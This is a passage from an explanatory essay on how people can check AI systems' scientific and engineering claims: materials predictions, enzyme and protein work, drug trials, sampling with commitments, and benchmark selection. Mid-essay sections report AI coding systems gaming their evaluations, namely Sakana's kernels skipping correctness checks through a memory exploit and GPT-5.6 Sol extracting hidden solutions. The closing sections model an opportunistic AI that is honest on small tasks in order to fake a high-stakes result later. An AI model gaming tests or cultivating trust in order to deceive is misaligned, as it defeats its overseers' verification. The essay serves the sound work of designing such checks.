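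Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, defined success more strictly, counting a prediction only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They picked 34 compounds from three large databases of computer predictions, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. They compared the samples' diffraction patterns with ordered and disordered models.

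| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| The right composition in a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version, or another solid mixture | 11 |
| Several separate materials | 11 |
| Something unclear, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

One failure was a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium. If the molybdenum and iridium atoms had taken up separate positions as predicted, the X-ray pattern would have had an extra line at 23.6 degrees, but that line was missing. A prediction this specific is a good test because nobody can reinterpret it after seeing the result.

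Of the six compounds in the first row, only three were clearly new. Two had already appeared in the literature, and another was a close relative of a known compound. The structure of one of the three new compounds differed from the prediction in the database the team had picked it from, although it matched the prediction in another database. Counting only predictions from the source database would leave two successes out of 34.

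Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe earlier searches with very different results. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 compounds they attempted in an already well-understood chemical family, but Narayan and colleagues failed with all 15 candidates in another family. A verifier therefore shouldn't apply a success rate from one kind of chemistry to another.

Generative AI has made it much easier to propose new crystals, but no easier to check whether they are new. One model proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971. Checking databases isn't enough. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that one database listed a compound of yttrium, tin and copper as theoretical even though a standard collection of known crystals already included it.

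### Is the result true, and did the AI find it?

The same question of novelty arose over the result of Claude's enzyme search, which Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes.

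Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA copies of RNA. They identified about 3,500 candidate systems and picked out 20 as especially promising. One of these, which Anthropic named ART, is found mostly in viruses that infect bacteria and has a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats near the enzyme's gene. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic says they did not know of the repeats or of an additional protein in the system.

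Human scientists then tested the system in Anthropic's laboratory and found that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNA molecules. This suggests that the repeats have a function but doesn't show what it is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" and said it might be a new way of editing genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Biologists could test that idea by changing the sequences in the row of repeats and predicting which DNA or RNA the system should act on next. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

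Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a paper about the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not see them.

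Whether ART exists and whether Claude discovered it on its own are separate questions. If two groups found the same pattern without sharing information, the pattern is more likely to be real. But Mestre says both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, which weakens this support because a flaw in that experiment could have misled them both. If Claude learned of the pattern from Mestre's drafts, it did not confirm his finding independently. The pattern could still be real, but Anthropic's announcement would be much weaker evidence that Claude can make discoveries without help.

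The public evidence doesn't settle where Claude got the idea. Anthropic's denial is specific, but the company has a stake in the answer and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Mestre has shown that Claude received his work, but not that anyone used it for training. Running the search again on an older model wouldn't help much, because he had been using Claude for about three years. A better test would be to give Claude newly collected DNA that no biologist has studied and count how many of the systems it finds are confirmed by later experiments.

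The dispute matters a great deal to Mestre, who may lose credit for years of work, and to anyone deciding how much to trust Claude's next unsupported claim. Someone who only wants to use the result has little reason to care, as with the Erdős solutions that turned out to be old.

### Blinding and unseen inputs

When Anthropic tested Claude's ability to design proteins, it took some of the precautions that the enzyme search lacked. Claude had to design binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Anthropic sent the designs to an outside laboratory, Adaptyv Bio, which tested each one at five concentrations of the target and repeated the measurements. The laboratory didn't know which version of Claude had designed which protein, so its staff could not favour the newest model, even unconsciously.

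pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that when Claude designed binders for all 15 targets in one session, 26.7% of the designs from one model and 22.6% of those from another worked. The rate rose to 35.1% when Claude tackled the targets separately. Protein design projects typically achieve 10 to 15%. For most targets, the AI also did better than people who had entered earlier design contests.

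The blinding supports the comparison between versions of Claude more than the comparison with people. Anthropic chose mostly well-studied targets, which may be easier than those in a typical project. In four of the six contests, Claude had access to the human entries. Anthropic told it not to use them, but that is much weaker protection than blocking access. A copied design would still stick to its target, so even accurate measurements from Adaptyv Bio could overstate what Claude can design by itself.

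### From the bench to the factory

A result that holds in a test tube may fail in a large tank. Many reactions give off heat, which escapes through the walls of the vessel. If a chemist makes the vessel ten times as wide, deep and tall, it holds a thousand times as much material but has only a hundred times the wall area. Each square centimetre of wall must then carry away ten times as much heat. The mixture can get hotter than it did on the bench, which may spoil the product or start a fire.

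A larger test may reveal problems that small tests would miss, however many were run. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a robotic system that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals while searching for the best recipes, then scaled production up 30-fold. If a batch 30 times as large were made in a single vessel of the same shape, each square centimetre of wall would have to carry away about three times as much heat. A factory might need another thousandfold increase, which would require at least one pilot plant in between.

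Drug trials proceed in stages for similar reasons. Phase I trials usually give a drug to a few people to look for dangerous effects and a tolerable dose. Phase II trials look for signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III trials test that benefit in larger groups for longer. A failure at any stage stops the drug before more people take it.

Rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs to come from AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and makes breathing progressively harder. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), patients on the highest reported dose in a Phase IIa trial, 60 mg a day, could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. This amount normally falls as the disease progresses,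 so the result is encouraging. But the trial was mainly designed to test safety, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years.

The Phase III trial should provide much better evidence. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors will know who is getting the drug. Keeping them unaware matters because the breathing test depends partly on effort. A patient who knows she is taking a promising new drug may blow harder, and a nurse who knows it may encourage her more. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. The trial's leading investigator expects approval to take three to four years if everything goes well.

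The company has also published less convincing evidence. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reports results from six "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood. All six gave lower ages for patients on the drug. Several research groups built the clocks independently, but all the samples came from the same 42 patients in the same 12-week trial. If those patients differed from the placebo group in some other way, all six results could be wrong for the same reason. It is also unclear whether a lower reading means a patient will live longer or breathe better.

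If rentosertib succeeds in Phase III, doctors will have good reason to prescribe it, but they won't know whether AI picks better drugs than chemists. Answering that would require results for every drug that Insilico's system proposed, including those the company dropped, and for a comparable set proposed by chemists working without it.

### Software that passes its tests

Testing software is much quicker than testing drugs, so an AI can try thousands of programs and keep the one with the best score. That score may come from a flaw in the test rather than a better program, a problem honest drug developers rarely face.

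In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana said that some of its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation. Sakana then admitted that the system had used a "memory exploit" to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it could find other ways around the tests. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that the company apologised and promised to revise its results.

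Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how such an exploit can work. A test runs a trusted program, which leaves the correct answer in the computer's memory. The AI's kernel then does nothing, which makes it seem extraordinarily fast. When the test reads the kernel's output from the same part of memory, it finds the old answer and accepts it.

This can happen without the AI intending it. Suppose one kernel in a thousand exploits the flaw by accident and appears to run 100 times faster. A system that keeps the fastest kernel will discard the 999 valid ones and deliver the broken one. Because selecting by test score can favor mistakes that the test misses, a verifier should examine a result chosen this way as if someone might have faked it.

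Sakana's users could have become suspicious without knowing how the exploit worked. If a calculation must read 10 gigabytes of data and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes per second, it takes at least 5 thousandths of a second. A kernel that appears to finish in one thousandth has skipped some of the work or was not timed correctly. The testers could also overwrite the old answer before each run, try inputs of unexpected sizes, and time the kernel from a separate program that it can't alter.

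A hidden test is useful only while the AI can't work out the answers from its scores. Suppose a firm has 20 secret yes-or-no questions and tells an AI its total score after each attempt. The AI can change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down, so after 21 attempts it can have every correct answer without understanding any of the questions. The firm should limit the number of attempts, reveal as little as possible about each failure, and save some questions for a single final test.

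A program may also pass an honest test and still not be good enough to use. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) using SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, AI systems fix real problems in public software projects and an automated grader runs tests on the result. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They objected to poor code quality and to changes that broke other parts of the software, and some changes failed to fix the original problem, as daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* explains.

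METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes written by people, all of which their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each AI system's approval rate by 68%. A system with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a comment on *Are LLMs not getting better?* points out, and more recent models may do considerably better. Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works equally well. Someone choosing code for a real project needs both the tests and a person who knows the project's requirements.

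### What outside tests cannot exclude

All these tests observe a system from outside, in a limited number of situations. A program that fails only on 29 February can pass every daily test for almost four years. A battery additive may be safe until someone charges the cell quickly in freezing weather after a year of use. More tests of the same kind may never produce the combination of conditions that causes the failure.

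A verifier who suspects such a fault can test the conditions most likely to trigger it, such as leap days, extreme temperatures and combinations of common drugs. This works for faults people can imagine, but someone who plants a fault can choose a trigger nobody would think to try. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a machine-learning model can plant a fault in it that no practical amount of outside testing will reveal.

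The verifier can still limit the damage. A firm can give new software to 1% of its users, watch for trouble, and keep the old version ready to restore. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, but some patients may already have suffered harm that stopping the drug will not undo.

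## Small test deliverables and what they show

A verifier who can't test the whole of a result can first ask the AI for a test deliverable, a smaller result that the verifier can check thoroughly and treat as evidence about the large one. Suppose the battery firm is deciding whether to pay for a factory, and the AI's cell design rests on 1,000 computer simulations and a new solid electrolyte. The firm could rerun 60 of the simulations, picked at random. It could make a few grams of the electrolyte and measure how well it carries ions. Or it could ask the AI to prove a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. Passing each of these tests would support a different conclusion.

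| Test deliverable | Example | What a pass supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the large work | 60 of the 1,000 simulations | Most of the simulations are sound | Whether a rare bad one ruins the design |
| A component the large work needs | The electrolyte | One necessary part works | Whether the other parts exist and fit together |
| An unrelated show of skill | The theorem | The AI is strong in that field | Whether this cell works |

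A failed component can rule out the whole design, because a cell won't work if its electrolyte doesn't carry ions. A pass is weaker evidence the more easily an AI without a working cell could have supplied the same component. Suppose the design has a 10% chance of being good, and every good design comes with a good electrolyte. If half of all bad designs come with one too, a pass raises the chance to 18%. If one bad design in twenty does, a pass raises it to 69%. The firm should therefore ask for whichever component would be hardest to make without the rest. Chemists have already published many solid electrolytes, so two layers that stay in contact for a thousand cycles without reacting would probably be better evidence.

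The theorem removes one reason for doubt, that the AI is too weak to do anything difficult, provided someone establishes that the AI found the proof itself. It is weak evidence that the AI is good at battery research, because an AI's skills can vary a lot even within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeeded at different parts of its own research. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A manager who judged the agents only by their monitoring would badly overestimate their ability to write that code.

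### What sixty clean checks show

If a share *p* of the parts is defective, a randomly chosen part passes with probability 1 − *p*, provided that the check itself is reliable. The chance that *n* random checks all pass is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 60 checks this gives:

| Share of parts that are defective | Chance that all 60 checks pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

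If 5% of the simulations were defective, the firm would have less than a 5% chance of seeing 60 clean checks. Statisticians would say the defective share is below about 5% at 95% confidence. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the share is below 5%, because that chance also depends on how common the firm thought defects were before checking.

For other sample sizes, this calculation has a simple approximation. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*pn*), and *e*^(−3) is about 5%, so *n* clean checks give an upper bound on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A bound of 1% takes 300 clean checks, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000.

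This helps a firm that has asked an AI to translate 1,000 technical manuals and can tolerate a few bad ones, but it is much less useful for a design or a proof that fails if any one part fails. If exactly one simulation in the 1,000 is wrong, and the cell catches fire because of it, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. The firm would have to rerun 950 for a 95% chance, which is almost as much work as rerunning them all. Sampling can reliably catch a single wrong step only if the work has a special form that spreads each error across many places, as in the rewritten proofs of the PCP theorem.

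If the firm's engineers can name 40 simulations on which the safety of the cell depends, the firm can improve its chances by rerunning all 40 and choosing the other 20 reruns at random. The random choices are still needed because the AI could have guessed which 40 the engineers would pick, and the engineers may have overlooked other simulations that affect safety.

Checking parts one at a time also misses faults in how they fit together. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR suggested that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the firm should still sample some pairs of consecutive simulations and confirm that the numbers produced by the first are the ones used in the second.

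### Fixing the work before drawing the sample

The arithmetic so far assumes that all 1,000 simulations exist. Suppose the AI has run only 100. If the firm asks for simulation 417, the AI can run it on the spot and hand it over. It can do the same for the other 59 requests, and every check will pass even though 90% of the work was missing when the firm started asking. The firm has learned that the AI can produce single simulations on request, which may be impressive but doesn't show that it had run all 1,000.

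To prevent this, the AI has to commit to all 1,000 files before the firm chooses which ones to open. The simplest way is to deliver them all first. If the AI has a reason to keep most of them private, it can instead deliver a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. The firm then draws 60 numbers by lottery, receives those files, and recomputes their fingerprints to check that they are the files the AI committed to.

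An AI with only 100 real simulations would have to commit to junk in the other 900 places, and its chance of surviving even three draws would be about one in a thousand. If only 5% of the places held junk, it would have a 4.6% chance of surviving 60 draws, as the table shows. The commitment ensures that the sample is drawn from something that already exists, but it doesn't make the sample any more sensitive to rare defects.

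If the AI declines to open a file, the firm has to count that as a failed check, whatever the AI's reason. Otherwise the AI could open the good files and make excuses for the rest.

### Known answers and tasks the AI did not choose

The firm may also want the AI to do new work, such as predicting which of 100 candidate materials will survive contact with lithium. If the firm has already tested 20 of them privately, it can give the AI all 100 in random order. If the AI gets 18 of those 20 right, the firm can expect roughly 90% of the other 80 predictions to be right, although with so few known answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The estimate is worthless if the AI can tell which materials the firm has tested, for instance because the firm tested only the cheap ones.

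Known answers are especially useful when an AI reports that it found nothing. If it says no material on the list will survive, but the firm knows of two that do, the firm has caught a failure it could not otherwise have detected. It still won't know whether the AI missed the two materials or withheld them.

Problems with known answers tend to be easier than the ones people want solved. Adamczewski and Bloom make this point in *FrontierMath Erdős* about First Proof, whose contributors had already found short proofs. Those proofs guarantee that a solution exists, but the problems may no longer be hard enough for the best systems. With open problems, an AI can fail simply because there was no solution to find. The organizers of another collection of open problems estimate that 10 to 40% of theirs can't be solved in the form requested.

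Whoever chooses the tasks also controls how impressive the results look. An AI that solves 3% of the problems it tries will have about nine successes after 300 attempts, and a company that publishes only those nine can make it look as if the AI solves open problems at will. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI admitted the company had tried other major problems without success, but that OpenAI had not disclosed how many. The article proposes fixing a set of open problems in advance and counting every failure.

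### Two solved out of 68

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, published such a test on 1 September 2026. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that his website then listed as open. He looked for conjectures that were interesting, seemed very difficult, and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each AI system got one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a solution counted only if it passed Comparator.

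A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, the oldest on the list, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the attempt cost $405.

The released version of the same system got seven out of ten right in the October round of First Proof. Someone who had seen only that score might have expected Astra to solve a good share of Bloom's list too. But Bloom's problems are harder, and the Lean requirement adds work that First Proof doesn't require, which can explain the difference without any dishonesty. The added work can be enormous. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Some of Astra's 66 failures may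 therefore have been failures to formalize a good idea within the budget, though Epoch can't tell how many.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup. These don't count toward its score, but they show how much the outcome varied.

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it |
|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 |
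| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, taken together | 0 of 172 |

Astra scored 3% on average, but it solved two of these problems every time, a few sometimes, and most never. A verifier who wants one particular result therefore can't infer the chance of getting it from the average, and six successes on Problem 74 are no reason to expect one on Problem 3. Problem 548 was among the few that Astra solved only sometimes, and a verifier who saw only the successful attempt would have thought that Astra could solve it reliably.

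Larger budgets led to more solutions. The benchmark run produced two for roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together produced five for over $220,000.

These results also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. A failure in September is therefore weak evidence about what a newer system can do. But 17 in 68 isn't any AI's success rate, because the page counts solutions by anyone, including people, and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed.

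### Half the time or four times in five

Tasks of the same kind can also get harder simply because they get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the equivalent for an 80% success rate.

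A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes for the first and 27 minutes for the second. METR reads both figures off a single curve, on which the odds of success fall by the same fraction each time the task doubles in length. To match the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the odds must fall by about a third per doubling. The other rows below come from extending the curve in both directions, and they are rough because METR did not publish them.

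| Time an expert would need | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes (published) | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes (published) | 50% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

A firm that tried this model on half-hour jobs would see it succeed at about four in five. If the firm then gave it week-long jobs because of those results, the model would fail at nearly four in five of them, even though its behavior hadn't changed. The table also shows why the claim that the model "can do five-hour tasks" is a poor reason to rely on its work on any particular five-hour task.

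Claude Opus 4.5 is a year old and newer models manage much longer tasks, but recent figures from real work show a similar gap. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from the same data that they reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes, a figure he raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He puts the equivalent for Google at nine minutes. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress, and his adjustment is open to dispute, but a modest error in it would not close a gap between minutes and hours. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus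 agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Comparisons based on spending show a similar pattern. METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents were better value than people only up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. When METR checked the apparent gains from two of the older models, they turned out to be random noise. A small success may be indistinguishable from luck, so a verifier should repeat it before drawing any conclusion.

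A test also provides no information about performance on tasks harder than its hardest one. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its abilities ended. At that time, only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR added much longer ones in November.

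Even a long task is informative only if the AI does it without cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in METR's test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

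### When a small result supports a larger claim

A small result is good evidence for a larger claim when the two tasks are similar in kind and difficulty, the AI could not foresee what the verifier would check, and the AI has the same incentives in both tasks.

A buyer can easily misjudge whether two tasks are similar in kind. Writing code and planning research may look alike, but they differ in how anyone can tell whether the AI has succeeded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The newest models came closer than those of a year earlier, with designs that METR rated "borderline above the bar". The same models are excellent programmers. A firm that wants to know whether an AI can plan its next five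 years of research should therefore test it on a smaller research plan, not on code. Ideally, the firm would already know the outcome of that plan and have kept it private.

Problems that share a label can also differ widely in difficulty. Terence Tao warned in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones had never received serious attention. An AI that has solved ten obscure ones may be unable to solve a famous one. If an AI that can't do the large task would still pass the small one 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that it can do the large one by at most about 1.1. If such an AI would pass only 10% of the time, a pass can multiply those odds by as much as 10. It is often worth paying for one expensive test instead of twenty cheap ones, because an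 AI that passes the first cheap test will probably pass the other nineteen.

The third condition rules out any test that the AI could prepare for separately, such as a demonstration of its own choice. Drawing the sample by lottery after the AI has committed to its work meets this condition, and so does setting a new, unpublished problem.

Committing first also evens out the AI's incentives, but only across work it has already handed over or fingerprinted. When it ran the 1,000 simulations, it couldn't know which 60 the firm would open, so it had the same reason to do each one properly. This doesn't hold for a larger result that the AI will deliver next year, because by then it will know the test is over and the firm has decided to trust it.

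## Why an AI with genuine small results may withhold or fake larger ones

Suppose an AI has delivered twenty small battery improvements, and each one has held up in the firm's tests. Now it offers the cell design on which the firm would stake its factory. The managers may feel that the AI has earned some trust, and that they can check this design less strictly than they would check a stranger's. Economists and spies have long known an argument against doing so:

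1. Small honest results earn trust.
2. Trust is worth more to a deceiver when more is at stake.
3. A deceiver therefore gains by being honest early.
4. Early honesty therefore doesn't distinguish a deceiver from an honest system.

An opportunist, here, is an AI that behaves honestly only while honesty serves its goals better than deception. Twenty good results may not rule out that an AI is an opportunist, though the argument doesn't imply that any particular AI is one. How far the argument applies depends on how patient the AI is, how fast the stakes rise, and whether the firm relaxes its checks.

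### What twenty passes reveal

Suppose 20% of AI systems are opportunists, and both opportunists and honest systems always deliver on small tasks. After one pass, the chance that the firm is dealing with an opportunist is

(0.20 × 1) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1) = 20%.

It is still 20% after twenty passes or a thousand, because both kinds of system were equally likely to pass each task. The record is informative only if the two kinds pass at different rates. The table assumes that the results of different tasks are unrelated.

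| Opportunists pass each small task | Honest systems pass each small task | Chance of an opportunist after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 3% |
| 100% | 95% | 41% |

In the middle row, opportunists sometimes cheat on small tasks and the firm catches them, so a clean record is reassuring. In the last row, honest systems make occasional mistakes, while opportunists take extra care because they have more to gain from a spotless record, so twenty passes double the chance that the AI is an opportunist. Nobody knows which row describes today's systems, so the firm can't assume that a long clean record is evidence of honesty.

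The passes do show that the AI is good at battery research. Unfortunately, that skill would also help it to produce a convincing fake.

### When deception pays

Suppose each period of honest work is worth 1 to an opportunist, measured in whatever its behavior tends to secure, such as continued use or more computing power. Each period of delay multiplies a gain's value by 0.9, so later honesty is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. If a deception would bring an extra 5 now but end the firm's trust, the opportunist declines it. If it would bring 50, the opportunist takes it, so the firm would see honest work on every small task before getting a fake result on the important one.

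This argument assumes that the firm will test a large result from a trusted AI less strictly than one from a stranger. Otherwise, the AI's good record does not help it deceive the firm. Anyone could check Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1 by multiplying them, so nobody had to trust him. The argument matters most for claims that depend on measurement or judgment, where checking is slow and a firm is tempted to save money by relying on reputation.

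A strict check on the large result can deter an opportunistic AI as well as catch it, provided the AI expects the check. If the firm would catch the deception nine times out of ten before it succeeded, the deception's average value to the AI would fall from 50 to 5, which is less than the 9 that later honesty is worth.

An impatient opportunist is easier to deal with. If the company running the AI will probably replace it soon, the right discount might be 0.5, which would make later honesty worth only 1. The opportunist would then take the deception worth 5, giving the company a chance to catch it on a fairly small task. Only a patient opportunist builds a perfect record and then fakes a large result.

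### Sobel's friends and enemies

In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) analyzed the problem of someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Asking the adviser which it is doesn't help, since both would give the same answer. An adviser can establish credibility only through its actions, by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel also identified situations in which an adviser benefits from exploiting this reputation.

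A two-round example loosely based on his model shows when that happens. The listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend rather than an enemy, and friends always tell the truth. An enemy gains the amount at stake when the listener follows a lie and loses that amount when the listener follows a true report. The listener finds out after each round whether the report was true and ignores anyone who has lied.

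| Stakes in the two rounds | Enemy lies at once | Enemy tells the truth, then lies | What the enemy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 10 | 1 | −1 + 10 = 9 | Waits |
| 1, then 1 | 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | Lies at once |
| 10, then 1 | 10 | −10 + 1 = −9 | Lies at once |

The enemy waits to lie only if the later stake is more than twice the earlier one. When the stakes are equal, an enemy lies immediately, so a true first report proves that the adviser is a friend. When they rise from 1 to 10, friends and enemies both give a true first report, and the listener still faces a 20% chance of an enemy in the second round. Early honesty therefore doesn't always separate friends from enemies, and it fails to do so when a firm tries an AI on something low-stakes before trusting it with a factory.

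Trusting the adviser in that final round may still be sensible, because the listener gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, even though one adviser in five will betray it. An honest track record doesn't remove that risk, so the listener has to decide whether it could withstand the loss.

In Sobel's model, an adviser who lies loses the listener's trust because the listener eventually discovers the lie. A firm that asks an AI for a ten-year research plan may never learn whether the AI left out the best option, so an AI that did could keep the firm's trust.

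### How long an impostor keeps it up

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that even a small chance that a player is of a certain type is enough to make imitating that type worthwhile for a long time. They studied a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals. If a rival opens a shop, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In each round, an ordinary chain earns nothing if it shares the market, loses 1 if it starts a price war, and earns, say, 2 if the rival stays away. A rival that opens a shop gains 1/2 if the chain shares and loses 1/2 if the chain fights.

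An ordinary chain store would like to fight early rivals to scare off later ones. The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that this can't work if everyone knows what the chain stands to gain. In the last round, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market. The last rival can work this out, so a price war in the round before would not scare it off, and the chain will share in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so every rival enters.

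Kreps and Wilson's only change was to let the rivals believe there is a small chance, such as 10%, that the chain is a tough one that enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain can now gain by imitating a tough one. With *n* rounds left, a rival stays away if it thinks the chance of a tough chain is more than 1 in 2^*n*. This threshold is about 6% with four rounds left and 12.5% with three. At 10%, rivals therefore stay away until only three rounds remain, however long the game is. If the chance is one in a thousand, they stay away until about the last ten rounds.

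The rivals learn nothing during those earlier rounds because an ordinary chain would fight just as a tough one would, so the chance that the chain is tough stays at 10%. They can learn from its behavior only near the end, when imitating a tough chain stops being worth the cost. If a rival enters with three rounds left, an ordinary chain fights only one time in three. A fight then raises the chance that the chain is tough from 10% to 25%, and another fight in the next round raises it to 50%.

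In the battery firm's case, the tough chain corresponds to an AI that is honest regardless of the payoff, and the ordinary chain to an opportunist. A price war corresponds to honest work that goes against the opportunist's immediate interest. Even a firm that is 90% sure its AI is an opportunist can get honest work from it for most of the relationship, but that work is not evidence that the firm's suspicion was wrong.

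In this model, an opportunist that knows it has reached the final round has no further reputation to protect, so the firm shouldn't announce which check will be the last. The informative tasks are those that would tempt an opportunist to fake a result, for example because a fake looks profitable and hard to detect. The firm could set such a task when it already knows the answer, provided the AI can't tell that it is a test.

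Impatience prevents the imitation here too. With these payoffs, an ordinary chain shares the market at the first challenge if it values a payoff in the next round at less than a third of the same payoff now.

### When starting small works

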